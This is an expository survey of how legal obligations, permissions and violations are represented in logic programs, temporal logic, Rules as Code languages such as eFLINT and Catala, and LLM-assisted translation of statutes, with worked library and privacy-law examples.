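First-order logic is the standard logic of objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some". The programming language Prolog implements part of it. According to Governatori and colleagues, Jones and Sergot relied on Herrestad's 1991 result that representing obligations in first-order logic could have counterintuitive consequences.

Herrestad explained in his 1996 lecture how he had come to the problem. In 1982 Sergot had sketched a way to put obligations and permissions into a logic program without a modal operator such as O. Herrestad argued in his master's thesis that such a program could not consistently represent an obligation together with a conflicting obligation that arises when the first is violated. His lecture gives a library example. A librarian ought to put a green note in each book, warning of a four-week limit. If the borrower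 has exceeded her allowance, the librarian ought to leave out the green note and insert a red one, warning of a two-week limit.

By 1996 he thought he might have been wrong. Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false, so adding a fact can make it withdraw an earlier conclusion. A designer can write that the librarian ought to use a green note unless the borrower is over her allowance, and a red one if she is. When a seventh book puts Anna over her allowance, the program replaces the first conclusion with the second, without contradicting itself.

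Herrestad's remaining objection was that in such a program violated obligations "simply vanish". Suppose the rules state that Anna ought to return her book by 10 May unless she has failed to do so, and that if she has failed she ought to pay a fine. On 11 May the program can conclude that she ought to pay, but no longer that she had a duty to return the book. If she asks what the fine is for, the program's conclusions include no broken duty that would explain it. Herrestad observed that outside computers, people continue to use violated obligations in arguments about guilt and blame.

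Lokhorst (1996), in *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, described a representation that does not have this defect. It depends on the difference between the sentence "Anna returns the book" and the phrase "Anna's returning the book". The sentence is true or false, whereas the phrase names an act, and an act can have the property of being obligatory just as a book can have the property of being heavy. Anna's returning the book can therefore be obligatory even when the sentence "Anna returns the book" is false, so the obligation remains when she breaks it.

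Ronald Lee had already written a Prolog program, DX, that worked in roughly this way. One of its rules lets whoever is chair permit other people to use the copier, which is a permission to give permission. Von Wright had given up treating obligation as a property of acts because he could not see how to handle such permissions. Lokhorst's solution is to name the permission being given as well, so that it becomes one more thing the chair may bring about.

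The simplest version of the system has no names for compound acts, so it cannot express an obligation to do one thing if one does another. Lokhorst added ways to combine names with "not", "and" and "or". He then added axioms. Under one of them, doing two things together is obligatory exactly when each of them is obligatory. With enough of these axioms, the property "is obligatory" satisfies the principles of standard deontic logic, and the contradiction over Anna's fine returns. Lokhorst had not studied how well the richer versions would run on a computer, but he expected the new "not" to cause the same computational trouble as ordinary negation.

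First-order logic can thus replace the operator O, but a designer who wants the usual inferences has to add them back as axioms. Herrestad considered modal logic dispensable in the way that wings are, since wings are only one way to meet the requirements of flight. He allowed, however, that a designer who rebuilt the whole structure of modal logic by other means might be said to have used it after all. He still recommended modal logic for the specification that a designer writes on paper before programming, because it helps to clarify the concepts and check that the requirements are consistent.

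### A privacy law in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes how things change over time. Engineers use it to check hardware and software, and some researchers wanted to use the same tools to check whether a business process obeys the law. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested the idea on a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

- Section 1 forbids the collection of personal information without a court order.
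- Section 2 makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids the collection of medical information by anyone who is not permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds on Monday, realises its mistake, and on Tuesday destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information but does not permit the collection, so the company had no right to collect the medical information and broke section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

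The temporal logic he used has an operator G, "now and always from now on", and an operator F, "now or at some later time". Let p stand for "the company collects personal information", m for "it collects medical information", d for "it destroys the personal information" and c for "it has a court order". The designer cannot forbid p by writing G(not-p), though that looks natural, because expressing the defence in section 2 requires describing a violation. G covers the present, so "G(not-p) and p" is a contradiction. The same problem arose when the designer entered Maria's duty to pay rent as a fact.

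Governatori therefore introduced a new connective, ⊗. The formula "not-p ⊗ d" is true if p never happens, or if p happens and d happens at the same time or later. His version of the Act has four formulas:

1. not-c → (not-p ⊗ d): without a court order, the company never collects personal information, or it does and makes amends by destroying it.
2. c → Fp: with a court order, it may collect personal information.
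3. G(not-p) → G(not-m): if it must not collect personal information, it must not collect medical information.
4. Fp → Fm: if it may collect personal information, it may collect medical information.

The company's conduct satisfies all four formulas. Formula 1 holds because the company destroyed the personal information, and formula 2 holds because it never had a court order. On Monday, formula 3 holds because "it never collects personal information" is false, and formula 4 holds because the company collects both kinds. From Tuesday on, the company collects nothing, so formulas 3 and 4 still hold. A program that checked these formulas would report that the company had complied with the Act.

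The mistake is using F for "may". Fp means that the company will collect personal information at some time, so the illegal collection itself makes Fp true. Governatori agreed that this expressed permission poorly, but thought it the natural choice. In deontic logic "permitted" means "not obligatory not", and in temporal logic F means "not G not", so if G stands in for O, F should stand in for P.

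In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied that he had shown only that this translation was wrong. They wrote three formulas in ordinary temporal logic that sort every possible course of events into full compliance, compliance after making amends, and violation. The formula for violation is F(not-c and (m or (p and not-Fd))). It is true if at some time, without a court order, the company collects medical information, or collects personal information that it does not then or later destroy. Monday's events make it true, so the program now gives the same answer as the lawyers.

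Governatori had already granted that a better formalisation might exist. One could list all the lawful courses of events and construct formulas to fit them, he wrote, but this would be "useless" because people would first have to do the legal reasoning themselves. In the 2022 retrospective, he and his colleagues added that neither his example nor Herrestad's is an impossibility result. Anyone who knows the right legal answer can find formulas that produce it, but people usually formalise law to find out the answer.

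This is a fair criticism of the three formulas. Under section 3, the collection of medical information depends on a permission. Alechina and colleagues make it depend directly on a court order, because they worked out that nothing else gives the permission. If Parliament amended section 1 so that a person's consent was also enough, the designer would have to change the rule for medical information too, even though section 3 stayed the same. The designer could avoid this by adding a plain statement, "the company is permitted to collect personal information", with a rule for when it is true, and making the medical rule refer to it. The logic would still be temporal, but it would contain a label for permission much like the one in the library frames.

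The example does not support standard deontic logic either. Governatori pointed out that the same paradox arises there. In that logic, an act is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable situation. So if a situation in which the company has made amends for the illegal collection counts as acceptable, the collection is permitted. Any logic that handles the Privacy Act has to distinguish an excused act from a permitted one.

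### Rules as Code

Since about 2018 several governments have experimented with writing legislation as computer programs, a practice known as Rules as Code. Governatori and colleagues think these projects repeat the debate of 1992 without taking account of it. They also found that deontic logic had made little progress in practice. Since 1992, *Artificial Intelligence and Law* had published 19 articles that used some form of it, and only four discussed actual applications: one on contracts, one on decision support and two on compliance. Governatori co-wrote three of the four. A count from one academic journal is weak evidence about the software that governments and companies use, but it fits what Herrestad had found in the expert systems of his day.

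The complaint about Rules as Code applies to some projects more than others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that places code beside the statutory text it implements. A program that calculates the tax someone owes is like the pension forecast in that nobody can violate the formula, so Jones and Sergot would not have asked for deontic logic. The same source describes a compliance tool that New South Wales built on its coded rules for community gaming, where violations are harder to leave out of the representation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a language that adds deontic and temporal operators to Catala, so that an obligation derived from one rule can be an input to another.

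eFLINT, a language from the University of Amsterdam, has included duties and violations from the start. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, give a reason that Jones and Sergot would recognise: a designer cannot make every legal duty impossible to break, so software must allow violations to happen, detect them and respond with penalties or compensation. They based their assessment of the language on 11 systems that use it, one of which is an operational service run by an industrial partner.

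A duty in eFLINT has a holder, a claimant to whom the holder owes it, and conditions under which it counts as violated. In the main example, an auctioneer ends the bidding, which creates a duty for the highest bidder to pay. The bidder violates the duty by delaying payment too long. Article 2 of the library regulations could take the same form, with Anna as holder, the library as claimant, and a violation once the date due has passed. The duty would then stay in force until an act such as returning the book ended it, so it would not vanish as in the program that Herrestad criticised.

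Forbidden acts in eFLINT count as violations but still take effect. If the librarian lends Anna a book on 12 May, the program can record both the breach of article 4 and the loan. The language can also represent the power to change what others must or may do, which the theory of normative positions could not express in the case of the Dean's signature. If a fellow student signs the form, that is also a violation, but it still gives Anna permission unless the designer writes the rule so that the permission depends on the signature being the Dean's.

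eFLINT does much of this with if-then rules and very little deontic logic. It defines a prohibition as the absence of a permission, but the designer declares duties and acts separately. The auction example creates a duty to pay without declaring any act of paying, so OA does not automatically bring PA with it.

Other researchers keep a proper deontic logic and try to reduce the work of using it. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report that experienced coders manage only four or five pages of law a day, and they ask language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule can conclude that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a stronger rule can override it. One clause of the code prevents a supplier from closing a complaint without the customer's consent,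 unless the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. Translating this clause takes a general rule that the supplier must not close a complaint, plus a permission for each exception. Horner's group gives an example translation that contains the four permissions but omits the general rule, so a program using it could never detect that a supplier had closed a complaint wrongly.

In the final comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. They had more difficulty with the conditions, and the best model fully reproduced 36 of the 52 rules that experts had written. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Not every mismatch is an error, since experts also differ. When three experienced coders independently translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. The experiment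 also provides little evidence about contrary-to-duty obligations, which the logic can represent but the models' instructions did not cover.

*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has language models write ordinary program code instead, with separate parts to determine whether a provision applies, whether someone complied with it and what legally follows. As in the library frames, a failed compliance check can trigger a penalty without an obligation operator.

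Either approach depends on the translator keeping definitions and duties apart. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4, by then an old model, had to translate "Every man is obliged to run". When the user entered "James", its program classified James as a man and obliged him to run without checking any fact about him, as it would have for any other name. The remedy is to put the qualification norm, which defines who counts as a man, in its own rule. Otherwise, changing the definition means editing every duty that mentions men. The study covered only four statements, but on two occasions both the model and the author reviewed code that ran without error and failed to notice that it expressed the wrong norm.
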